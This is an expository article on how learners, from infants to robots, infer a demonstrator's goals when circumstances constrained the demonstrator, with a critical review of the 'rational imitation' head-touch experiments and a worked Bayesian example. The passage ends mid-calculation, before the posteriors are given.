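# Inferring What a Demonstrator Intended When the Demonstrator Was Constrained

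## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

People, some other animals and some robots learn tasks by watching someone else perform them. Watching saves trial and error, but a demonstration shows only what the demonstrator did in particular circumstances, and the learner usually wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to do. When circumstances dictated part of the performance, the learner has to separate that part from what the demonstrator intended. Developmental psychologists have studied how infants do this, and engineers who train robots from human examples face the same problem in practice.

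Suppose someone carrying a loaded tray pushes a door open with an elbow, walks through and sets the tray down in front of some guests. An observer could copy the use of the elbow, the opening of the door or the delivery of the tray. Most people would immediately disregard the use of the elbow, because the person's hands were full. That inference draws on what the observer knows about hands, trays and doors, and on a guess about what the person would have done without the tray, neither of which is visible in the movement itself.

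### The terms, applied to the door

A *demonstration* is an observed performance of a task from which a learner tries to learn. The performer is a *demonstrator* even without meaning to teach, as with the person carrying the tray. The *goal* is the outcome the demonstrator acts to bring about, here guests with food in front of them. The *means* is the particular way the demonstrator pursues it, here going through this door elbow first. A *constraint* is anything that removes options from the demonstrator or makes them harder to carry out. The tray does both. The person can't use a free hand on the handle while holding the tray, and freeing a hand would take the extra step of putting the tray on the floor.

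A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, here from the kitchen to the guests' table. The *choice set* contains all the actions or trajectories the demonstrator could have produced at the time. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, use the term for the demonstrations a given person can show a robot, and stress that this set varies with the person's physical and cognitive abilities. For the person with the tray, it includes using an elbow or a hip, backing through the door and calling for help. The learner sees one member of the set and has to guess the others.

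A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by assigning higher numbers to what the agent prefers. Jonnavittula and Losey follow a common practice in robotics and compute the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of its measurable features. For the door, the features might be whether the guests get their food, how much spills, how long the trip takes and whether an elbow touches the door. A person who only wants to serve the guests puts a large positive weight on the first feature, negative weights on spilling and delay, and a weight of zero on the elbow. Whether the demonstrator cared about the elbow is then a question of whether that last weight differs from zero. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

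### One action, several intentions

The question "What did the demonstrator intend?" has more than one true answer. In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so pumps water, replenishes the supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. She ordered these descriptions so that each gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last gives an intention in all the earlier ones. Asking "Why?" leads from one description to the next. For example, a demonstrator pushes with the elbow to open the door, and opens the door to take the tray through and serve the guests.

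So a claim about what somebody intended needs to specify a level. At the level of bodily movement, the person did intend the elbow push, in the sense that it wasn't a stumble, but they had no preference for using an elbow. Asking why they used an elbow *and not a hand* brings this out. The answer "My hands were full" gives a constraint, while "I didn't want to touch the handle" gives a further goal. The movement is the same and equally deliberate in both cases, but the learner has a reason to copy it only in the second.

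The level at which the goal is described also determines how much freedom the learner has. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, give the example of making coffee, which an observer can divide into sub-goals such as fetching water and heating it, and then into single grasps and steps. A learner who adopts "open the door" as the goal will open the door, while one who adopts "serve the guests" may pass the plates through a hatch instead, and will still know what to do in a house without the door.

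Some results of an action have no place in this order, such as the draught that the open door lets in. A person who doesn't notice the draught is not letting it in intentionally, because Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply to something the agent did not know about. If the person notices and doesn't care, philosophers disagree about whether letting it in is intentional. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows about the poison and says that he was only doing his job, and she finds that his answer falls outside the range by which she defines intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that he poisons the household intentionally, though he did not intend the harm. The dispute matters a good deal for blame but little for a learner, because the man did not pump in order to poison anyone on either account.

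A learner can't infer the goal from the final state either. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, describe a person in a kitchen who moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers in storage, or the box may have been in the way of the bowl. Both the final arrangement and the list of actions fit either reading, so Huang and colleagues examine the box's path and ask which purpose it served more efficiently. The door is a smaller example of the same difficulty. If it is open when the guests have their food, an observer can't tell from that whether anyone wanted it open.

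### Copying the movement, the result or the goal

Writers on social learning use "imitation" in more than one sense. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* distinguishes broad definitions, which include copying any observed behaviour, from narrow ones, which include only copying the means to a specific goal. The door example requires distinguishing only three procedures. *Imitation* is copying the movement. *Emulation* is reproducing the observed result by the learner's own means. *Goal inference* is first working out which outcome the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and only then considering how to reach it.

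Suppose a demonstrator carrying food to guests pushes a door open with an elbow because both hands are full, and the learner watching has both hands free. An imitator pushes the door with an elbow too. An emulator turns the handle, which reproduces the result if the result was an open door. A learner who infers the goal brings the guests food, using a hand on the door if one is free and an elbow if not, and takes another route if there is a better one.

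Emulation and goal inference look alike as long as the demonstrator succeeds. Suppose the person trips and drops the tray. The result is broken crockery, and only a learner with some idea of the goal would respond sensibly. Psychologists disagree about how much understanding of goals emulation involves. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, early accounts assumed that an emulator needs only the visible result and no grasp of goals, but 18-month-olds complete actions that they have only seen fail.

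In *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, Lopes, Melo and colleagues built the distinction into a program. It scores each action open to the learner on three things: the learner's own prior preference, which favours saving energy; whether the action reproduces the observed end state; and how well it fits the intention inferred from the demonstration. The program then adds the scores using weights that sum to one. A learner with all the weight on the first score ignores the demonstration. Shifting the weight to the second produces emulation, and shifting it to the third produces what Lopes and colleagues call imitation, by which they mean copying only what the demonstrator seems to have intended. For example, they note that people repeating a sentence don't repeat the speaker's cough.

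### Why the alternatives matter

The smallest example has two states, X and Y, and two actions, A and B, both of which lead from X to Y. The demonstrator performs A. The two actions tie on the end-state score because both reach Y. A scores higher on intention because the demonstrator chose it when B was also available, so "reach Y by means of A" explains the choice better than "reach Y".

In the door example, X is the closed door, Y is the open door, A is the elbow and B is the hand. If the demonstrator's hands are free, the program infers that using the elbow was part of the intention. If the demonstrator's hands are full, B is not an option. A person who wants the door opened with an elbow and a person who just wants it open would then do the same thing, so the score for intention is also tied, and the learner's own preference for using a hand breaks the tie. Lopes and colleagues used this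 mechanism to reproduce a well-known experiment in which infants watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead, with her hands either free or occupied.

An action is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives the person had. *The question of ‘what to imitate’* (Carpenter, Call and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an actor who pushes a lever with his foot. A robot told to imitate him might well use its foot too. But if the actor's arms are broken, the robot might do better to use its hands, because the constraint does not apply to it.

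Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* treats goal, means and situational constraints as three parts of one representation, linked by the *principle of rational action*, the expectation that an agent takes the most efficient action its situation allows. An observer who knows any two of the parts can infer the third. For example, someone who stands behind the person and sees only a back and an elbow, but knows that the person wants to get through the door, can infer that the person is carrying a tray.

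An observer who sees only the action cannot tell what the demonstrator intended. Someone who pushes a door open with an elbow may have full hands and just want to get through, or may have free hands and dislike door handles. Csibra and Gergely call inferring a goal from an action an *inverse problem*, because the evidence admits several solutions and the observer must make further assumptions to choose among them. Many of these assumptions concern the demonstrator's constraints.

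### Kinds of constraint

Some constraints are bodily, such as full hands, broken arms, a short reach or a tremor. They occur even in kinesthetic teaching, where a person teaches a robot by moving its limbs by hand. *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (2021) notes that there are limits to how many joints and how much weight a person can move this way.

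Other constraints come from the interface between the demonstrator and the machine that performs the task. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, describe people who steer a robot arm with a joystick and must switch modes to control different axes. The arm could make one smooth sweep, but under the joystick it makes a slow series of separate movements. Li and colleagues distinguish these demonstrators from clumsy ones. These demonstrators reach the correct goal and choose the best of the actions they have, but at each moment those actions are only a subset of what the robot can do, and the learner may not know which subset.

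Informational constraints are harder to spot. The person with the tray may not know that the door opens automatically for anyone who steps on the mat. That option was physically available, and in this sense it belongs to the choice set, but someone who didn't know about it never rejected it, so opening the door with an elbow isn't evidence about whether they like automatic doors. In one of Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations, a person steers a point towards a goal and wants to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance around the point. A route close to the lava may reflect only how late the lava came into view.

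Mental constraints are limits on attention, memory, planning and speed of thought. Somebody keeping six full glasses level on a tray may not think of the side entrance, and a video of them would not show that they had too much else to think about. Jonnavittula and Losey include a crude version of such a limit when they restrict how often their simulated people can change a command, to mimic human response times.

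Normative constraints are rules, promises and safety limits that forbid an action while leaving it physically possible. Suppose the door belongs to a hospital kitchen where staff must not touch handles with their hands. A learner with free hands can ignore the tray, but the rule about handles may well apply to the learner too. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) deals with demonstrators who keep to limits of this general sort. Its method starts from a known cost function, searches for trajectories that score lower on it than the demonstrated one, and treats those as unsafe, because a demonstrator free to take a lower-scoring trajectory would have taken it.

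### Copying what was forced and discarding what was meant

A learner can make two opposite errors, both of which start from a mistaken estimate of the demonstrator's choice set. The first is to copy behavior that circumstances forced on the demonstrator. Jonnavittula and Losey describe a user who wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright but who, with a joystick, can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. The robot overestimates the user's choice set by including every trajectory the arm could execute, even those that spill nothing. It therefore concludes that the user rejected the trajectories that spill less and wants the coffee spilled.

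The second error is to discard something the demonstrator intended. It comes from an estimate that is too small, or from a habit of dismissing any movement without an obvious use. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* mentions people who clink glasses before drinking or bow in greeting, which may make no sense to a newcomer at first. An observer who mistook the clink for clumsiness would leave it out and fail to learn the toast.

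Jonnavittula and Losey compare the worst cases, assuming for simplicity that the demonstrator always picks the best available option. A robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates it can learn nothing and keep its earlier beliefs. They recommend erring toward underestimation. That seems right for a spilled cup, but a learner that has learned nothing falls back on its own habits, such as putting a hand on the handle in the hospital kitchen, and how safe that is depends on the habit.

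When someone carrying a tray in both hands opens a door with an elbow, an observer can't tell whether that person also follows a hygiene rule against touching the door by hand. The full hands completely explain the elbow, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that there is no rule. But a person who keeps the rule and a person who has never heard of it would open the door the same way while carrying a tray. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see them come back with empty hands.

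## Whether infants allow for a demonstrator's constraints

When someone carrying a tray in both hands opens a door with an elbow, most adults assume the person used the elbow because their hands were full. Psychologists have tested whether infants who can hardly talk make the same allowance. In the best-known experiment, a demonstrator turned on a lamp with her forehead, and the result suggested that infants make this allowance by 14 months. Other researchers have since explained the result without assuming that infants reason about constraints, and one team that repeated the experiment in 2017 found no effect.

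### A lamp lit with the forehead

The experiment grew out of a study of memory. *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988) tested whether 14-month-olds could watch an action and perform it a week later without having tried it in between. Meltzoff divided 36 infants into three groups of 12. The imitation group watched an experimenter perform six actions with six objects, such as pulling a toy dumbbell apart and making a stuffed bear dance on a string. In one action, the experimenter leaned forward from the waist and touched the top of a box with his forehead, and an orange panel lit up. Meltzoff chose this action because he wanted one that infants don't produce by themselves, and none of more than two dozen infants in his pilot studies had done it.

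On the second visit each infant had 20 seconds with the box. Meltzoff counted a head touch if the infant's forehead reached the panel, or if the infant strained towards it and came within about 10 centimetres. He included these near misses because infants in bulky clothes couldn't always bend far enough. Eight of the 12 infants in the imitation group met this standard. None of the 24 infants in the two control groups did, including 12 who had seen the panel light up while the experimenter rested his hands on the sides of the box and pressed a foot switch.

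Meltzoff concluded that infants distinguish an adult's means from the goal and copy the means as well. The psychologist Michael Tomasello added that they do so by identifying with the adult. They understand that the adult chose one means among several, and they choose the same one. Neither explained why an infant with two free hands would press the box's panel with its head. The procedure may partly explain it. Meltzoff disconnected the light before the second visit so that an accidental touch couldn't remind infants of what the box did. An infant who pressed the panel with a hand therefore got no light, and may then have tried the head. Nobody can check this, because Meltzoff didn't report how often infants used their hands.

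### A jump over nothing

Separate research suggested that infants ought to have used their hands. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues published an experiment with moving shapes. It relied on *habituation*, in which infants look less and less at a scene that repeats, then look longer again when something strikes them as new or odd. The infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Then the researchers took the rectangle away. Some infants saw the small circle make the same jump over empty space, and others saw it travel straight to the large circle.

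The straight path was the new movement, so infants who attended only to movement should have looked longer at it. In this experiment and a later one, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the old jump, while 6-month-olds did not show the pattern. Gergely and Csibra explained this with the principle of rational action. They proposed that infants expect efficiency, and the jump is efficient only when the rectangle is in the way. On their account, an infant who knows the goal and sees that the obstacle has gone can work out what the circle should do now without having seen it.

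Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that an infant only needs to tell normal behaviour from abnormal behaviour to look longer at the jump. Things that are heading somewhere don't usually take detours, and an infant may have noticed this without understanding why an agent picks one route over another. Looking times also don't show whether infants would use such an understanding when they act themselves.

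### The blanket

If infants do expect efficiency, Meltzoff's result is puzzling, because it is easier to press a panel with a hand than with the head. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suggested that the infants had noticed that the experimenter's hands were free and that he didn't use them. They might have supposed that he had a good reason for using his head. If so, infants should copy the head action less when the adult's hands are occupied, because that would explain why she didn't use them.

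Gergely and his colleagues brought 30 infants of 14 months to the laboratory, and 27 returned for a second visit a week later. On the first visit, the adult said that she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 14 of these 27 infants, the hands-occupied group, she wrapped it round her shoulders and held it closed with both hands. For the other 13, the hands-free group, she laid it over her shoulders and left her hands visible in front of her. In both groups, she then bent down and lit a lamp with her forehead three times. The touch-operated lamp stood on top of the box because the adult's head and hair had often hidden Meltzoff's glowing panel in a pilot study. The researchers left the lamp working for the second visit, so infants could also light it by hand.

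*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), the one-page paper that made the experiment famous, reports that 69% of infants in the hands-free group copied, compared with 21% in the hands-occupied group. The 2001 report gives 75% and 27%, but those figures don't fit its own counts. It says that 12 infants copied altogether and that 11 in the hands-occupied group did not. That means 9 of 13 infants copied in the hands-free group (69%) and 3 of 14 in the hands-occupied group (21%). The test statistic in the 2001 report also follows exactly from these counts, so the 2002 percentages are almost certainly right.

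If the blanket made no difference, a gap of 48 percentage points or more would arise by chance less than one time in fifty. But the study tested so few infants that the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from about 15 to about 80 points.

However, every infant in both groups touched the lamp by hand at least once, and most did so more than once. Of the 12 who copied the head touch, 9 had used a hand first, and the lamp had lit up each time. So most of these infants added the head touch after they had already lit the lamp, rather than choosing it as their way to get the light.

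### Two comparisons

Gergely and his colleagues used the term *rational imitation* for copying a demonstrator's method only when the demonstrator's constraints don't explain it. They think an infant does this by making two comparisons, one while watching and one while acting.

While watching, the infant compares what the adult does with what she could have done instead. If the adult is holding a blanket closed, her hands are occupied, so her wish to light the lamp is enough to explain why she uses her forehead. If her hands are lying on the table, she could have used them more easily. The infant assumes that the adult is sensible, and infers that using the forehead must have some advantage that isn't visible.

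While acting, the infant compares the adult's action with what the infant's own situation allows. After the blanket demonstration, the situations differ because the adult needed to use her forehead, while the infant's hands are free and using them is easier. After the hands-free demonstration, the situations match, so whatever made the forehead a good choice for the adult should make it a good choice for the infant.

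The experiment tests the first comparison much better than the second, because the researchers varied whether the adult was constrained but never whether the infants were. The infants had free hands in both groups and used them in both. To show that infants also take account of their own constraints, researchers would have to occupy the infants' hands. If Gergely and his colleagues are right, infants with full hands should use their heads after either demonstration.

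They also had to explain why an infant who has just lit the lamp by hand would go on to use the forehead. In 2001 they guessed that the infant may have wanted to remind the adult of her funny action, or may have been trying it out to discover what was good about it. Two of the original three researchers later decided that the account had a deeper problem. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely note that the 2002 paper treated both copying and not copying the head touch as evidence for the principle of rational action, and they call the proposal "un-falsifiable" as it stands.

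That charge is fair for either group taken alone. The idea can explain copying by saying that the infant found a hidden reason for the action, and not copying by saying that the infant found the action inefficient, so nothing an infant does could count against it. But comparing the groups does test the idea, because equal copying after both demonstrations would have counted against it. Király and colleagues keep the part of the account that deals with the blanket, in which infants use the principle to set aside whatever the adult's circumstances explain. However, they think infants copy the unexplained head touch because the adult addressed them as a person does when teaching.

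### A dog and a chimney

Schwier and colleagues tested the idea with younger infants and without a blanket. They showed thirty-two 12-month-olds a toy dog and a cardboard house with a door and a wide chimney. An adult walked the dog up to the door, made it pause and nudge forward twice, then backed it off and made it leap down the chimney. The door was open for half of the infants and shut for the rest, which left the chimney as the dog's only way in. Before handing over the dog, the adult opened the door if it was shut and drew every infant's attention to the open door.

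When the door was open during the demonstration, 13 of 16 infants put the dog down the chimney at least once in two attempts, compared with 7 of 16 when the door was shut. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first attempt. Almost all of the difference came from the second, after the infants had seen the whole demonstration again. Infants who used both ways in one attempt always used the door first, just as most of the infants who copied the head touch had used a hand first.

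This result matters for the arguments that follow because the adult wore nothing unusual and infants moved the dog by hand in both groups. But infants in the shut-door group saw the closed door swing open just before their turn, and they may have put the dog through it because it had just opened, whether or not they had thought about why the adult used the chimney. Schwier and colleagues drew attention to the door equally in both groups, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

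### Whether the blanket distracted the infants

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the odd sight of an adult wrapped to the chin in a blanket drew the attention of infants in the hands-occupied group away from the adult's head. On this account, the infants copied less because they had taken in less of the action, not because the adult's hands were occupied.

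To test this, they had to separate the oddness of the blanket from the constraint it imposed. They assigned 58 infants aged 14 months to four groups and let them try the lamp straight after the demonstration. Two groups repeated the original conditions and replicated the original result. Significantly more infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free (10 of 14) than when she was holding the blanket (4 of 14).

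In the third group, the adult put on the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game. She held it closed throughout, kicked the ball to the infant instead of throwing it, and let the parent help once they had sat down at the table. By the time she lit the lamp, the infant had grown used to the blanket and had five minutes of evidence that her hands were unavailable. If infants reason about constraints, they should have copied the head touch as rarely as in the ordinary blanket group, or more rarely. But 11 of 15 copied it, which is significantly more than the 4 of 14 in that group and practically the same as when the adult's hands were free.

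For the fourth group, Beisert and colleagues added a distraction instead of reducing one. The adult's hands were free, but she set up two boxes with red smiling faces on either side of her. If distraction reduces copying, fewer infants should have copied her than in the original hands-free group. Eight of 15 did, a rate halfway between those of the two original groups and not significantly different from either. Beisert and colleagues did find a significant trend when they ranked three groups in the order of hands free, smiling faces and blanket. But the hands-free and blanket groups already differed, and that difference would produce much of the trend whatever the result in the smiling-faces group. The fourth group therefore adds little to the evidence for distraction, which rests on the 15 infants who got used to the blanket.

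Those 15 infants are still a serious problem for rational imitation, and Beisert and colleagues think they rule it out. A defender could reply that the long game changed what the infants believed about the adult. If she keeps a blanket closed through a whole ball game when she could let go at any moment, infants may start to think she prefers not to use her hands. Nobody has tested this explanation, and nobody predicted such an effect beforehand.

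The original experiment contains one piece of evidence that the blanket didn't distract infants from the head touch. Of the 11 infants in the hands-occupied group who didn't copy it, 6 pointed at the adult when they saw the lamp again a week later, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and his colleagues took this to mean that these infants remembered the head touch and decided against copying it. But the infants might also have pointed because the adult had worn a blanket the week before, or simply because she was there.

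### Whether infants need their hands on the table

Harold Bekkering, who co-wrote the original study, proposed the other main rival explanation in 2011 with Paulus, Hunnius and Vissers. They noted that infants who bend down to touch a lamp with their foreheads put their hands on the table to steady themselves. The adult in the hands-free group also had her hands on the table, but the adult with the blanket did not. According to the theory of *motor resonance*, seeing an action activates the observer's own programme for performing it, if the observer has one. Only the hands-free demonstration matched something the infants could do.

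Paulus and colleagues varied the position of the adult's hands and whether she could use them. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes three of these variations. In one, a large button held the blanket together and the adult's hands hung free underneath it. In another, she held both hands up in the air. In the third, she rested her hands on the table with a ball under each. Infants copied the head touch most when her hands were on the table, with or without balls under them. In a later experiment, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without supporting themselves, and the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared, as motor resonance predicts.

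Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, defended rational imitation in a reply that focused on the button. An adult knows that someone whose blanket is held by a button has her hands free, but a 14-month-old may not know what a button does. The infants could not see the demonstrator's hands while she bent down. She had used them a moment earlier, for example to move her chair, but infants may have treated that as a separate event. The scene may have looked to them just like the one in which she held the blanket closed, in which case both accounts predict little copying.

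They raised the same objection to a variation that at first looks more damaging. The adult, in her buttoned blanket, pressed the lamp with a hand and nothing happened, and then she lit it with her head. An infant who reasons about means should copy the head touch, since the hand has just failed, but fewer infants did so than in the ordinary hands-free condition. However, the experimenters switched the lamp off before giving it to the infants, so an infant who pressed it by hand and got no light may have decided it was broken.

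Paulus and colleagues also tried a lamp that didn't light up during the demonstration, and infants copied the head touch less. Buttelmann and Zmyj answer that without the light, an infant has no reason to think the adult was trying to light anything. Touching the lamp becomes the goal, and it isn't clear what rational imitation predicts in that case.

These replies work for the button and the dead lamp, but not for the adult who held her hands in the air. Infants could see that both her hands were free and still copied her less. The adult who held a ball in each hand is a more ambiguous case, because she could have put the balls down, though an adult holding a blanket could let go of it too. Beisert and colleagues explain both results by arguing that raised hands distracted infants because they are a strange sight, while the balls stopped attracting attention once the adult had finished playing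 with them. Motor resonance can't explain another of their results. After the long game with the blanket, 11 of 15 infants copied the adult even though her hands were under the blanket and nowhere near the table.

### Two studies from 2017

Heimann and colleagues tried to confirm both earlier findings, that infants remember the head touch and that they copy it more when the adult's hands are visible. They tested 30 infants with an average age of 16.6 months in a laboratory, and 33 with an average age of 13.3 months at home or in day care. The infants waited about half an hour in the laboratory and about ten minutes elsewhere before they got the lamp. The results confirmed the first finding, since 29 of the 63 infants copied the head touch, while only 2 of 41 had used their heads without a demonstration. The second finding was not confirmed, because infants copied at the same rate, 46%, whether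 the adult's hands were visible (12 of 26) or covered by the blanket (17 of 37).

Chance could hide a moderate effect in a sample of this size. A rough 95% interval for the difference extends about 25 points in either direction, so it excludes the 48-point gap found in 2002 but not a gap of 20. A difference in procedure may also matter. The original adult said that she was cold, and in other versions she shivered, while Heimann's experimenters wrapped themselves up without speaking. Without an explanation for the blanket, infants may not have thought that the adult had to hold it. But Zmyj and two colleagues had reported in 2009 that 12-month-olds copied selectively without any verbal explanation when the experimenter's hands were tied to the table, which is hard to mistake for a choice. The infants did not copy selectively when the hands were only covered.

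This null result is usually counted against rational imitation, but it counts just as much against the rival explanations, distraction and motor resonance. The blanket covered the experimenter's whole upper body, so it should have distracted infants as much as in earlier studies. It also kept the hands off the table, which should have weakened any motor resonance. If either explanation were complete, copying should have dropped whether or not anybody mentioned the cold.

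In the same year, Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) reported the opposite outcome from a larger sample in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model's Constraints*. They tested 82 infants aged 14 months. Each infant watched an adult perform two strange actions, one with her hands free and one with her hands full. She operated one box with her forehead and another by sitting on it. For the sitting action, she either carried a cardboard box, which kept her hands full, or put it down first. Overall, infants copied more often when her hands were free.

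The result varied with which of two boxes the infants saw first, one that lit up or one that played a tune. Infants who began with the light copied in 22.5% of trials when the adult's hands were free and in 5% when they were full. Infants who began with the tune copied in 13.3% and 11.7%, which is no real difference. None of the theories explains why the order should matter. The first trial for infants who started with the head touch and the light is the part of the experiment closest to the original, and it showed the effect clearly, though in a small group.

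| Study | Average age | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 14 months | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 14 months | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Király and colleagues, first experiment | 14 months | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 16.6 months | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 13.3 months | 7 of 16 | 7 of 17 |
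| Gellén and Buttelmann, first trial with head and light | 14 months | 4 of 9 | 0 of 13 |

Gellén and Buttelmann had hoped to decide between the theories by showing each action twice. If the blanket distracts infants, it should distract them less the second time, so they should copy more when the adult's hands are full. If infants look for the most efficient means, they should copy less when her hands are free, because by then they have found out that using a hand works. If they are interested in why she chose that action, seeing her repeat it should make them copy more. Motor resonance predicts no change.

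Copying rose in both conditions, which fits none of these predictions completely. When the hands-occupied condition came first, the percentages correspond to only 2 of 38 infants copying on the first trial and 3 of 35 on the second. Gellén and Buttelmann report this rise as significant over the full response period, but a difference of one infant is too small to decide between the four theories.

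Under some conditions, infants probably do copy less when the adult is holding a blanket. Several laboratories have found this, including one that set out to explain it away. But the effect depends on details such as whether the adult has said that she is cold and how long she has worn the blanket. It is much less certain that infants *reason* about her hands. The experiments with the toy dog and the jumping circle support this independently of the blanket studies, but the results from infants who got used to the blanket are strong evidence against it.

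A large study across many laboratories could narrow this down, and infant researchers now have the means to run one. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review ten years of such studies by the ManyBabies consortium. Across 67 laboratories, infants preferred the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. Several later projects gave null results or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, including one in which 37 laboratories tested whether infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. McMillan and colleagues don't discuss the head touch, but their experience suggests some caution about any effect that rests on groups of about 15 infants. They also warn that testing more infants won't settle what a given behaviour means. A study of a thousand infants could establish that the blanket reduces copying and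 still not show whether it does so by distracting them.

### Chimpanzees and dogs

Chimpanzees and dogs have given similar results. Buttelmann and colleagues showed chimpanzees a person who operated devices with the head, the foot or the backside. The chimpanzees copied the odd action in 37.5% of trials when the person's hands were free and in 18.8% when they were full. These chimpanzees were "enculturated", meaning raised or trained by humans, and may not be typical. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, finds that even such apes are poor at copying unfamiliar actions compared with children. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, describes an experiment in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use the mouth. Dogs that saw her with a ball in her mouth used their own mouths, while dogs that saw her with her mouth empty tended to use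 a paw. Huber, who worked on that experiment, says it is still open whether dogs think about what the other dog wanted or only weigh up the action, the result and the visible obstacles. Beisert and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that if dogs behave like 14-month-olds in this task, it may not require much reasoning, and that a ball in the mouth may distract a dog as a blanket distracts an infant.

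### Whether the inference is sound

The evidence about infants doesn't settle whether it is right to discount an action that the demonstrator's circumstances forced, since infants could make that inference mistakenly or fail to make it when they should. An infant who misses the head touch because it is looking at the blanket will use a hand on the lamp, which is sensible, but its reason is unrelated to the adult's hands. A roboticist who builds the inference into a machine, as Lopes and colleagues did, needs it to be valid whether or not any infant makes it.

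For the adult with the blanket, the inference is sound if she really couldn't use her hands. Using her forehead is then no more evidence of a preference than using an elbow is when someone is carrying a full tray. But she could have let go of the blanket and been cold for a few seconds, so the infant needs to judge how much she minds the cold compared with how much she minds bending down to touch the lamp with her forehead.

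The inference that Gergely and his colleagues described for the adult with free hands goes further than the evidence. Her choice of an awkward action over an easy one suggests that she had some reason for it, but it doesn't show that the forehead is a better way to light lamps. She may have been playing, trying to make the infant laugh, or showing how this particular lamp is supposed to be used. Most of the infants who copied her had just lit the lamp by hand, which was evidence against the forehead's being more effective. Trying the forehead as well was still reasonable, since it took a few seconds and might have revealed why she used it.

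## Calculating the intention from the action and its alternatives

An adult who lights a lamp with her forehead when her hands are free probably has a reason for doing it that way. The probability depends on how often someone without such a reason would use her forehead anyway, and on how common such reasons are. An observer who estimates both can calculate the probability and see where in the calculation it matters that the adult's hands are full.

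### From goals to actions and back

The calculation starts with a prediction: given what someone wants and what she can do, how likely is each action? Researchers most often use the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(action | goal, choice set) = exp(beta × reward of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(beta × reward) over every option in the choice set

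Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The reward is the action's value to someone with that goal, minus the effort. *Beta* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best. When beta is 1, she picks an option about 2.7 times as often as one worth one unit less.

A constraint removes terms from the sum in this formula. If the adult's hands are full, using her forehead is worth as much to her as before, but the term for using her hand drops out, so each remaining option makes up a larger share of the sum.

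*Bayes' rule* then turns the prediction round:

P(goal | action, choice set) = P(action | goal, choice set) × P(goal) ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidate goals

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing the action. The result is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form by supposing that an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. The Boltzmann formula is then the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions, and a larger shortfall means a smaller beta. This is a reasonable model of scattered mistakes, but it fits people who make the same mistake every time much less well.

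### The head touch in numbers

Suppose that light is worth 5 units to an adult who wants it, that pressing the lamp with a hand costs 1 unit of effort and that bending down to use the forehead costs 3. Some adults might also care about using the forehead, and for them it is worth 4 units more. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to infants. They give the following rewards:

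| What the adult wants | Prior | Hand | Head | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the light | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The light, and to use her head | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Set beta to 1. The adult touches the lamp with her head, and her hands are free, so all three options belong in the sum. The probability of a head touch is then:

- if she wants only the light, exp(2) ÷ (exp(4) + exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 ÷ (54.60 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.117
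- if using her head matters too, exp(6) ÷ (exp(4) + exp(6) + exp(0)) = 403.43 ÷ (54.60 + 403.43 + 1) = 0.879
- if she wants neither, exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−1) + exp(−3) + exp(0)) = 0.050 ÷ (0.368 + 0.050 + 1) = 0.035

If a blanket occupies her hands, the first term in each sum disappears:

- if she wants only the light, 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1) = 0.881
- if using her head matters too, 403.43 ÷ (403.43 + 1) = 0.998
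- if she wants neither, 0.050 ÷ (0.050 + 1) = 0.047

Multiplying each probability by its prior, and dividing by the total of the three products, gives the posteriors:

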